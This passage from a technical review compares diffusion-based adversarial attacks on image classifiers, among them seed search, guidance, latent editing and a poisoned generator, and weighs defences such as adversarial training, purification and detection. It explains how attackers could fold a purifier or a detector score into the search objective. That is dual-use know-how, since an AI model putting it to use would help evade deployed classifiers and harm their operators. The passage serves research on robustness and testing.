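| Inception-v3, similar | 37.9% | 63.4% | 93.3 | 98.9 |
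| ViT-H, random | 34.2% | 70.0% | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| ViT-H, similar | 35.8% | 66.0% | 98.8 | 96.2 |

NatADiff's pictures transfer much better in every row, but Collins and colleagues say that visible defects in one run degraded the pictures and inflated its 70.0% success rate.

The rates for plain guidance look too high for faint pixel patterns only when they are compared with results on photographs. When PGD, a standard pixel attack, was run on ResNet-50, it fooled the other eight classifiers only 7.3% of the time, barely more than the 5.7% error rate on unaltered photographs. Generated pictures need their own baseline. In the 2023 experiment by Mao and colleagues, a strong classifier disagreed with the prompt on 28.4% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures without any attack. If version 1.5 behaves similarly, plain guidance may add very little transfer of its own, as the hypothesis predicts. That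 would also explain why the rates hardly depend on which classifier supplied the guidance.

The same baseline would account for a large part of NatADiff's transfer. Running the unguided generator on the same prompts would measure that baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include this test.

NatADiff's higher transfer may also come partly from pictures that contain both objects. If the prompt "banana and burger" puts a banana in the picture, several classifiers may label the picture "banana" without clearly being wrong.

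Collins and colleagues also claim that NatADiff's pictures resemble natural errors more closely than those made with plain guidance. The FID results support this for random wrong labels, although the gain with ViT-H is small. For similar labels, NatADiff did worse than plain guidance with two of the three classifiers.

This FID may also be lower, and so look better, for pictures that are hard to recognize. Three attacks that edit photographs scored between 76.8 and 85.5 when aimed at ResNet-50. Collins and colleagues attribute these scores to the original photographs, but those photographs scored 94.7 before any attack, so the attacks must have lowered the figure. Editing may have brought the pictures closer to natural errors or blurred the features that normally identify a class.

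### Changing several intermediate states

HAM, the method in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), starts from a real photograph. It compresses the photograph into a latent array and runs a deterministic sampler backwards for 12 steps of a 30-step schedule. It then denoises the array over the same 12 steps, changing it at each one.

Wang and colleagues object to attacks that change one array and then run the sampler as usual, as attacks on the initial noise do. Diffusion determines an image's general layout first and its details later, so they consider a single early change badly suited to it. They also argue that errors from that change accumulate until the image leaves the data manifold.

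The evidence is a comparison between the noise the network predicts while reconstructing the unaltered photograph and the noise it predicts after an attack. For single-point attacks, the gap between the two kept growing and was largest at the last step. With HAM, the predictions stayed much closer to the originals.

This is a problem when the aim is to preserve a photograph, but it has little bearing on realism. Two freshly drawn seeds also lead to different noise predictions, and both can produce ordinary pictures. The generator learned to start from Gaussian noise, so a search that ends at an ordinary seed gives the sampler the kind of input it was built for, with no later correction needed. The objection is stronger when the search leaves the typical set, as EvoSeed may do at its widest bounds.

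HAM's ablation also weakens the case against changing only one step. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, a basic version that changed several steps under ordinary text guidance had an FID of 69.7, worse than the 62.9 of DiffAttack, a single-point method. HAM reached 61.9 only after Wang and colleagues stabilized it. They replaced the text guidance with the network's self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another. They also removed the part of each push that lay in the direction of the predicted noise, and reset the mean and variance of each channel to those of the unaltered photograph.

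A seed search could borrow the last step, although resetting the mean and variance would not repair a seed with its values sorted.

The comparison between HAM and DiffAttack is fairly well matched because it uses the same photographs and classifiers, and the running times are similar (21.6 and 29.9 seconds per picture). With ResNet-50 as the substitute, average transfer was 66.6% for HAM and 60.4% for DiffAttack. With Inception-v3, it was 56.1% for HAM and 34.5% for DiffAttack, but 62.3% for ACA, another single-point diffusion attack. ACA's pictures differed far more from the originals and took over 200 seconds each. Changing several steps, as HAM does, therefore seems to help when the picture must stay close to a photograph, but it doesn't always give the highest transfer.

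### Editing the latent of a photograph

Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack runs a photograph partway back through the noise schedule, uses gradients from a substitute classifier to change the resulting array, and then denoises it. The sampler and prompt stay fixed.

DiffAttack is also designed to fool the diffusion model itself. The model's cross-attention maps show which parts of the picture correspond to each word of the prompt. The attack moves this attention away from the labelled object, since changes that fool the diffusion model may also fool other classifiers. It keeps the self-attention maps close to those of the original image to limit distortion.

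The photograph's existing label is a useful guide to the true label if the edit leaves the object intact, but the edits can be large. In one example, the largest change to a colour value was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for three pixel attacks. In the SCOOTER study, people who rated DiffAttack's pictures usually noticed that something was wrong.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leave out the diffusion process entirely. They compress a photograph x with Stable Diffusion's encoder, change the latent array y, and expand it with the decoder D. The search minimizes

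−(F's average loss on resized and cropped copies of D(y)) + 10 · average over i of max(|D(y)ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255, 0)

The second term has the same form as the soft bound in the 2018 GAN search. It is a weak restraint because it averages over the whole picture. If every colour value exceeded the limit by another 16/255, the penalty would be only about 0.63, while the loss can rise by several units.

The published quality figures confirm that the pictures break the limit of 16. Their average PSNR, a measure of pixel error in decibels, is 22.26, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. If every picture had stayed within the limit, the average would have been at least 24.05.

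With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the Latent Transfer Attack fooled the eight other classifiers 88.7% of the time on average, against 45.9% for DiffAttack. Both attacks were tested on the same photographs and classifiers, but the Latent Transfer Attack's changes were more visible. Eight participants judged 19.0% of its pictures to be unmodified, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's and 91.5% of the clean photographs. Much of the extra transfer may come from making larger changes.

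Shaar and colleagues present the decoder as an image prior that keeps changes smooth and consistent with the structure of real images. They did measure smoother patterns than pixel attacks produce. But the decoder does much less to keep the content realistic, and their attack has no later denoising steps to make the result more realistic.

### Changing what the generator learned

The attacker can also change the generator's training data, as in *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024). If many of the training pictures labelled "cat" are cats that F misreads, the generator can learn to make such pictures from ordinary seeds with an ordinary sampler. The attacker needs control over the training data, but doesn't need access to F once the generator is trained.

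Training on misread pictures has moved the generator's data manifold, but the seeds would still pass every test of whether they are typical. If the training pictures contain faint attack patterns, the generator may learn to reproduce them, and if some have wrong labels, it may learn to draw the wrong object.

An ordinary seed guarantees a picture that is ordinary *for its generator*, which is useful only if the generator's training pictures were suitable. If they were, this guarantee is the main advantage that a seed search ending at an ordinary seed has over guidance, because guidance can produce an abnormal picture from an ordinary seed.

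One way to compare the two approaches is to run the *unguided* deterministic sampler backwards from each attacked picture and check whether the recovered seed looks like a Gaussian draw. If a guided picture needs a very unusual seed, the generator would almost never make it without guidance.

### Why results from different papers rarely match

Attack success rates depend heavily on who ran the test. Five papers report tests of how often DiffAttack's images, made with ResNet-50 as the substitute, fooled other classifiers.

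| Reported by | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 43.9% | 17.4% |
| Collins and colleagues | 47.1% | not tested |
| Huang and Tang | 42.1% | 35.9% |
| Shaar and colleagues | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 65.7% | 49.7% |

The rates for ViT-B differ by a factor of almost three, although the attack and the substitute are nominally the same. Dai and colleagues ran DiffAttack on generated pictures, while the others used photographs. The classifiers also misread unattacked photographs at different rates. Inception-v3 misread 7.6% of them in the tests by Collins and colleagues and 19.5% in those by Wang and colleagues.

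Reported results for NatADiff vary even more. Collins and colleagues report that 60.1% of its images with random wrong labels transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, while Huang and Tang report 18.7%. Perhaps one figure includes every misclassification and the other includes only images classified as the chosen label, but neither paper confirms this or rules it out.

None of these five papers tested EvoSeed. Dai and colleagues came closest to comparing seed search with guidance when they ran the 2018 GAN search with BigGAN as its generator. It fooled ResNet-50 in 96.8% of attempts, against 99.8% for AdvDiff. The GAN search's images transferred better than those from the targeted version of AdvDiff, with 35.3% against 14.9% on Inception-v3 and 30.1% against 17.8% on ViT-B. Each attack raised FID by about 31%, from 19.3 to 25.4 for the GAN and from 12.3 to 16.2 for the diffusion model.

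Seed search's apparent advantage here may come from the generators, which differ between the two attacks. Dai and colleagues say that the GAN search often produced images of the target class itself, which would also raise its transfer rate. A fair test would run both attacks on one diffusion model, with the same conditions, classifiers and computing time, and have people label the images.

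## What the found images mean for defences and for robustness testing

Seed search endangers a deployed classifier only if an attacker can give it a generated image as input, which depends on where the classifier's images come from.

| Source of the classifier's pictures | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| users upload them | run a generator privately, search the seed and upload the result |
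| a text-to-image service filters its own output and lets users pick an integer seed | make fresh draws |
| the same service, but it picks the noise itself | repeat the request |
| a camera that the operator controls | hold up a print or a screen |
| users submit copies of a registered original | make small changes to the original |

EvoSeed can't run on an integer seed, because neighbouring integers give unrelated noise, so the user can't move the noise slightly in a chosen direction. Kotyan and colleagues ran the generators for their filter examples on their own hardware, so those examples fit the first row better than the second.

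A camera changes a picture's lighting, angle and blur. Since EvoSeed stops at the first picture the classifier misreads, many of its pictures would probably no longer be misread after those changes. The last row is the norm-bounded setting, where the system rejects any picture too far from the original.

Even in the first row, an attacker who will accept any misread picture can upload fresh draws or a real photograph that is hard to classify. Without a copy of F, a search may take thousands of uploads, which a limit per account would hinder. These conclusions follow from what each method needs, not from tests on deployed services.

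### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change δ to each training picture x, then adjusts the classifier's weights w to cope with it:

minimize over w the average of: max over |δ| ≤ r of loss(F(x + δ), y)

where y is the label of x. The training therefore covers pictures within r of a training picture, and a newly generated picture is usually much further away than that. Raising r doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough change can turn the picture into something else while y stays the same.

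Even within the limit, the training mostly covers changes that move a picture off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, attacked pictures of letters whose manifold they knew exactly, because they had written the program that drew them. The attacks moved the pictures off the manifold almost at right angles, so the nearest point on it was nearly always the original picture. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), using a local approximation of the manifold for CIFAR-10, reports that attacks that had to leave the manifold needed much smaller changes than attacks that had to stay on it. Only the changes that stayed on the manifold made visible sense, such as giving a plane the features of a bird.

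A search for the worst *small* change will mostly find off-manifold changes. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that adversarial training ignores on-manifold examples, and *NADD* (2026) makes the broader point that adversarial training does poorly against attacks that weren't included in the training.

EvoSeed's success against robustly trained classifiers fits this account. In 2025, Collins and colleagues provided a second test with two Inception classifiers, one of them adversarially trained. The attacks in the table used gradients from ResNet-50, so neither Inception model was used to make the images.

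| Pictures | Misread by ordinary Inception | Misread by adversarially trained Inception |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered photographs | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| PGD (small pixel changes) | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| plain guidance, random wrong label | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| NatADiff, random wrong label | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong label | 68.3% | 66.8% |

PGD added 4.2 points to the ordinary model's error rate and 2.3 points to the adversarially trained model's. Adversarial training changed the error rate on the generated pictures by less than two points. Some NatADiff pictures show both objects, so the last two rows overstate both models' errors. These results are only supporting evidence, because the adversarially trained model dates from 2018 and the pictures were made with guidance rather than seed search.

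### Purification

A purifier cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Chen and Lu (2025) explain in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* that the noise must be strong enough to drown out the attack but weak enough to preserve the object. Typical settings go only 10% or 15% of the way through the noise schedule. The purified picture lies closer to the purifier's training distribution than the input did.

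Purification pulls pictures towards the distribution the purifier has learned, so it can't bring a picture closer if the picture already comes from that distribution. Suppose the purifier has learned exactly the distribution from which the generator draws. A fresh draw then has the same distribution before and after purification. The classifier F therefore has the same error rate on both, say 4.2%, so purification creates as many misreadings as it corrects.

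Purification could still correct F's reading of many pictures found by a search. As a rough model, suppose that F misreads seeds whose component along one direction is above 1.73, and that purification replaces a quarter of the seed's variance with new noise. For a seed just past the boundary, the purified component would have a mean of 1.73 · √0.75 = 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of such pictures would end up on the correct side. A tester who sees this might overestimate the purifier's robustness, because the searcher can treat the purifier and F together as the target. EvoSeed needs only the final confidences. The purifier's randomness would make those noisy, so the searcher might have to average several runs per picture.

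This argument is weaker when the generator and the purifier were trained on different images. A Stable Diffusion image may be unlike the images an ImageNet purifier was trained on, and the purifier would then change it more. Images from the thin bands between classes are another exception. *FlowPure* (2025) describes some purifiers that directly raise an image's likelihood under the learned distribution. Such a purifier might push an animal halfway between a husky and a wolf towards one or the other, but not necessarily towards the class given in the condition.

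Most of the measurements concern small pixel changes to photographs. They matter here because they show how much a purifier's apparent strength depends on the attack:

- *Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attacks on diffusion purification. One trained a cheaper network to imitate the purifier, at a cost of about 2,000 GPU hours, and left accuracy at 68% or more. A gradient attack brought the estimated worst-case accuracy down to 14.1% after 100 iterations.
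- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why one popular shortcut fails. The shortcut, BPDA, calculates gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. That is nearly true of JPEG compression but far from true of a diffusion purifier.
- *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attacks with gradients through the whole denoising chain do break DiffPure.

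*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) states flatly that existing defences fail against unrestricted attacks. The survey also lists a diffusion-based attack whose images still fool classifiers after DiffPure and JPEG compression. Neither result comes from seed search, and Kotyan and colleagues didn't run their images through a purifier, so the argument about matching distributions still needs a direct test. One could purify 10,000 fresh draws and 10,000 images found by EvoSeed, then check whether the error rate falls only for the EvoSeed images.

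Purification also degrades ordinary pictures. Chen and Lu compared clean ImageNet photographs before and after purification. DiffPure's PSNR was 25.50 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 14 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their own purifier, which isn't a diffusion model, scored 34.80, or a change of about 5. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly finds that purifiers mostly smooth out an attack and rarely restore the original picture.

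Chen and Lu attribute part of the harm to a difference in training. Classifiers usually train on recoloured and rotated copies of their images, while diffusion models don't, because they would learn to draw odd colours. A purifier may therefore "correct" an unusual colour that the classifier could have handled. If a real photograph was taken in strange light, purification could cause the classifier to misread it.

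### Detection

Some detectors look for adversarial inputs by measuring how unusual a picture is. One method that Chen and Lu describe uses the error a network makes when it fills in missing parts of the picture, and assumes that attacked pictures follow a different distribution from clean ones. That assumption fails when the misread picture is an ordinary sample from a good generator.

Other detectors estimate whether a picture came from a generator, which has little to do with whether F reads it correctly. Suppose F misreads 4% of 9,000 photographs and 4% of 1,000 generated pictures, or 400 in total. A detector that flags 90% of the generated pictures and 1% of the photographs would flag 990 pictures, of which F would have misread about 40. The detector would miss about 360 errors and stop about 950 pictures that F read correctly.

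These numbers are invented, but better detection wouldn't reduce the errors much, because most of them are in photographs. A site that bans generated pictures for other reasons would still gain some protection against seed search. A text-to-image service would gain none, since every picture that goes through its filter is generated. An attacker with access to the detector's score could also add it to the search objective.

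### Is on-manifold robustness just generalization?

If adversarial training, purification and detection all target pictures that are unusual in some way, the obvious alternative is to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues argued for this in 2018, claiming that robustness to on-manifold adversarial examples is "essentially generalization", meaning accuracy on new pictures from the same distribution.

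Their argument starts from the assumption that real pictures lie on a low-dimensional manifold, on which each point has a latent code z. An on-manifold adversarial example is a picture on it that F labels wrongly although its original label y is still the most probable one:

F's label for x̃ ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error. A classifier with fewer test errors should therefore also have fewer on-manifold adversarial examples.

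To test this, they trained small networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 pictures, with five networks for each set size. Their synthetic dataset contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For handwritten characters and small pictures of clothes, they approximated the manifold with a separate generative model for each class. They then used gradients to search the latent codes, moving each coordinate by at most 0.3.

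As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of this search fell together. The two were closely related for the letters and the handwritten characters, and less closely for clothes, where the generative models were less accurate. The success of ordinary pixel attacks hardly depended on test error, except against networks with adversarial training.

The evidence supports the claim that on-manifold errors are test errors, but it doesn't show that the test error rate and the search's success rate are interchangeable. Their relationship depends on the size of the latent space, and the approximate manifolds had only ten latent coordinates. Suppose the errors form a half-space in a random direction, as in the earlier discussion of the isoperimetric inequality. With ten coordinates and a limit of 0.3, the search could move a code by about 0.78 in that direction. Test errors of 1%, 4.2%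 and 10% would then give success rates of about 5%, 13% and 23%, so the two rates would rise together much as they did in the experiments. With a diffusion seed of 3,072 coordinates and the same limit, all three success rates would be nearly 100%, and the search couldn't be used to tell a good classifier from a bad one.

Another weakness is that seed search relies on the condition to keep the label unchanged, much as Stutz and colleagues relied on each class's generative model. They acknowledge that some of the images they found are not strictly on the true manifold, and most of the face images were not very realistic. *Adversarial Spheres* avoids the problem because an attack that keeps a point on its own sphere can't change its class, but no such rule exists for photographs.

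For seed search, the claim holds to the extent that the found pictures are ordinary samples that still show the condition. The search is then a quick way to find ordinary test errors, and the remedy is to lower the error rate with more training data or a better classifier. For ordinary users, halving the error rate halves the number of misread pictures. A lower error rate helps much less against an attacker who can search, because errors that are a thousand times rarer are still close to almost every seed.

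### An error found is not an error rate

A successful search proves that at least one misread picture exists, but estimating how often the classifier F will misread pictures in use requires a random sample.

Here is an example with invented counts. A tester generates 2,000 pictures from fresh seeds, with the conditions in the proportions expected in use. F disagrees with the condition on 84 of them. People look at those 84 and confirm that 50 show the requested object, so the estimated error rate is 50/2,000 = 2.5%. For an estimate p̂ from n pictures, the Wilson 95% confidence interval is

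(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

which here runs from 1.9% to 3.3%.

The interval covers only random sampling error. The other 1,916 pictures, on which F agreed with the condition, could also contain errors, such as a frog that was generated under the condition "mushroom" and that F also classifies as a mushroom. If people check 200 of these pictures and find no errors, the error rate among them could still be as high as 1.5%, which would add 28 errors to the 50. Checking 1,000 and finding none would lower that 28 to about six. Checking the agreements may therefore require more human labels than checking the disagreements.

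If n fresh random draws contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 2,800 draws without an error would put the rate below 0.11%. A full EvoSeed search on CIFAR-10 also generates 2,800 pictures, but finding no errors among them gives no such bound, because the search doesn't draw them at random.

The difference matters when comparing classifiers. The L2-robust classifier, for example, beat the standard one on fresh draws (3.90% against 4.20% misread) but not under search. Kotyan and colleagues don't give the number of fresh draws. If it was 10,000 for each classifier, each rate has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, and the order could easily be due to chance. Establishing a difference of 0.3 points with separate samples would take roughly 68,000 pictures per classifier. Testing both classifiers on the same pictures should take fewer, because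 only pictures that exactly one of them misreads affect the comparison.

### What the generator rarely draws

Even a perfect sample of fresh seeds gives only the classifier's error rate on generated images. The rate on real photographs may differ because the generator produces some scenes too rarely.

Take the classifier that relies on open water to recognize sharks. Suppose it misreads 60% of photographs of sharks on sand and 2% of other shark photographs. If 5% of real shark photographs show sand, its error rate on sharks is

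0.05 · 60% + 0.95 · 2% = 4.9%

If the generator puts only one shark in 200 on sand, the measured rate is 2.3%, less than half the true rate. Drawing more seeds would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Strong guidance probably makes this error worse, because it reduces the variety of the images.

The bias can also go the other way. In the 2023 experiment by Mao and colleagues, a strong classifier disagreed with the prompt on 28.4% of Stable Diffusion's pictures but misread only about 11% of real photographs. Some of the gap must come from pictures where the generator drew the wrong thing, and some may come from styles rare in photographs.

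One remedy is to generate the rare scenes separately. A tester can generate 1,000 images of sharks on sand and 1,000 of sharks in water, measure F's error rate on each set, and weight the results by how common each scene is in real photographs. This works only for scenes that the tester thinks of and the generator can draw, so a test set of real photographs is still necessary.

### Generators as a source of test cases

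Software engineers who study automatic test generation for classifiers have paid more attention to invalid pictures than most researchers who work on attacks. Dola and colleagues checked three earlier techniques in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) and found that all three produced many invalid inputs. Those inputs also inflated test coverage, a measure of how much of a network's behaviour the tests exercise. A meaningless picture can raise the coverage score by triggering unusual activity inside the network, without revealing anything about real use.

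Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that automatic validators accepted 84% of generated inputs, but that the expected label was not always preserved. A validator of this kind checks whether a picture resembles the training data, so a clear picture of a frog passes even if the test expected a mushroom.

When Maryam and colleagues began their diffusion searches with large steps, people judged between 23% and 100% of the pictures valid, depending on the task. The team also ran searches that began with steps a tenth of the size, which one might expect to preserve the label better.

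| Task | Requested class confirmed, small first steps | Requested class confirmed, large first steps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 of 44 (14%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 15 of 66 (23%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 29 of 78 (37%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 39 of 86 (45%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 65 of 71 (92%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

Starting with small steps clearly helped only with house numbers. This may be because the search doubles its step size whenever it gets stuck, so small first steps don't keep it near the starting seed.

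Useful test cases are slow to find. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds per picture. An average search used about 350 pictures, which would take about 11 minutes if the model generated them one at a time. Since 43% of the finds were confirmed, each confirmed error would take about 26 minutes. Maryam and colleagues note that older generators are much faster and suggest using them for simple tasks.

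*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, HyNeA, that does not search for a seed. It starts from random noise and keeps the diffusion model's weights fixed, but attaches a second network that adjusts the model's internal values. For each test case, HyNeA generates a picture, runs the classifier on it, and uses gradients through all the denoising steps to train the attached network until the classifier fails. The adjustments build up during sampling, so, as with guidance, an ordinary seed does not guarantee an ordinary picture.

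Weissl and colleagues report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generative test methods at a similar running time, and human ratings of realism up to 90% higher. They also say that the older methods, which perturb or recombine latent codes, often leave visible distortions. The ratings are encouraging, but they only compare realism between methods. To count failures, a tester would need to know what share of the pictures still show the intended object.

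### Training on the found images

Kotyan and colleagues suggest that EvoSeed's pictures could help improve a classifier's accuracy and robustness, but they didn't test this. The nearest evidence comes from Stutz and colleagues, who repeatedly searched the latent codes for misread pictures during training and trained the network on those pictures. This considerably reduced test error on the synthetic letters, especially when there was little training data. The benefit was smaller but still clear on handwritten characters, and it diminished on pictures of clothes. For the clothes, replacing the generative model with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar changes restored the benefit, which suggests that the generator's imperfections had reduced it. Stutz and colleagues expected better generators to help more.

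*Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023) reports that on-manifold adversarial examples generally improved accuracy more than off-manifold ones. Adding PGD examples to the training data made some of the tested models worse. Neither study used images found by searching diffusion seeds.

The program would label such pictures with the condition, even when they show something else. If people confirm the condition in only 43% of the finds, as in the CIFAR-10 search by Maryam and colleagues, more than half of the new training labels would be doubtful, and many would be wrong. The classifier would then learn to call a frog a mushroom, and the next search might look less successful for that reason alone. Someone should check the labels before training, at least for the pictures on which other classifiers also disagree with the condition.

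A fair test would also need to control for the number of added images. Wang and colleagues have shown that ordinary generated images, labelled by their conditions, improve adversarial training, so any gain from the found images might come from having more data. One could train three copies of a classifier, the first on the original data alone, the second with 10,000 images from fresh random seeds added, and the third with 10,000 checked images from the search added, then compare their error rates on real photographs not used in the search.
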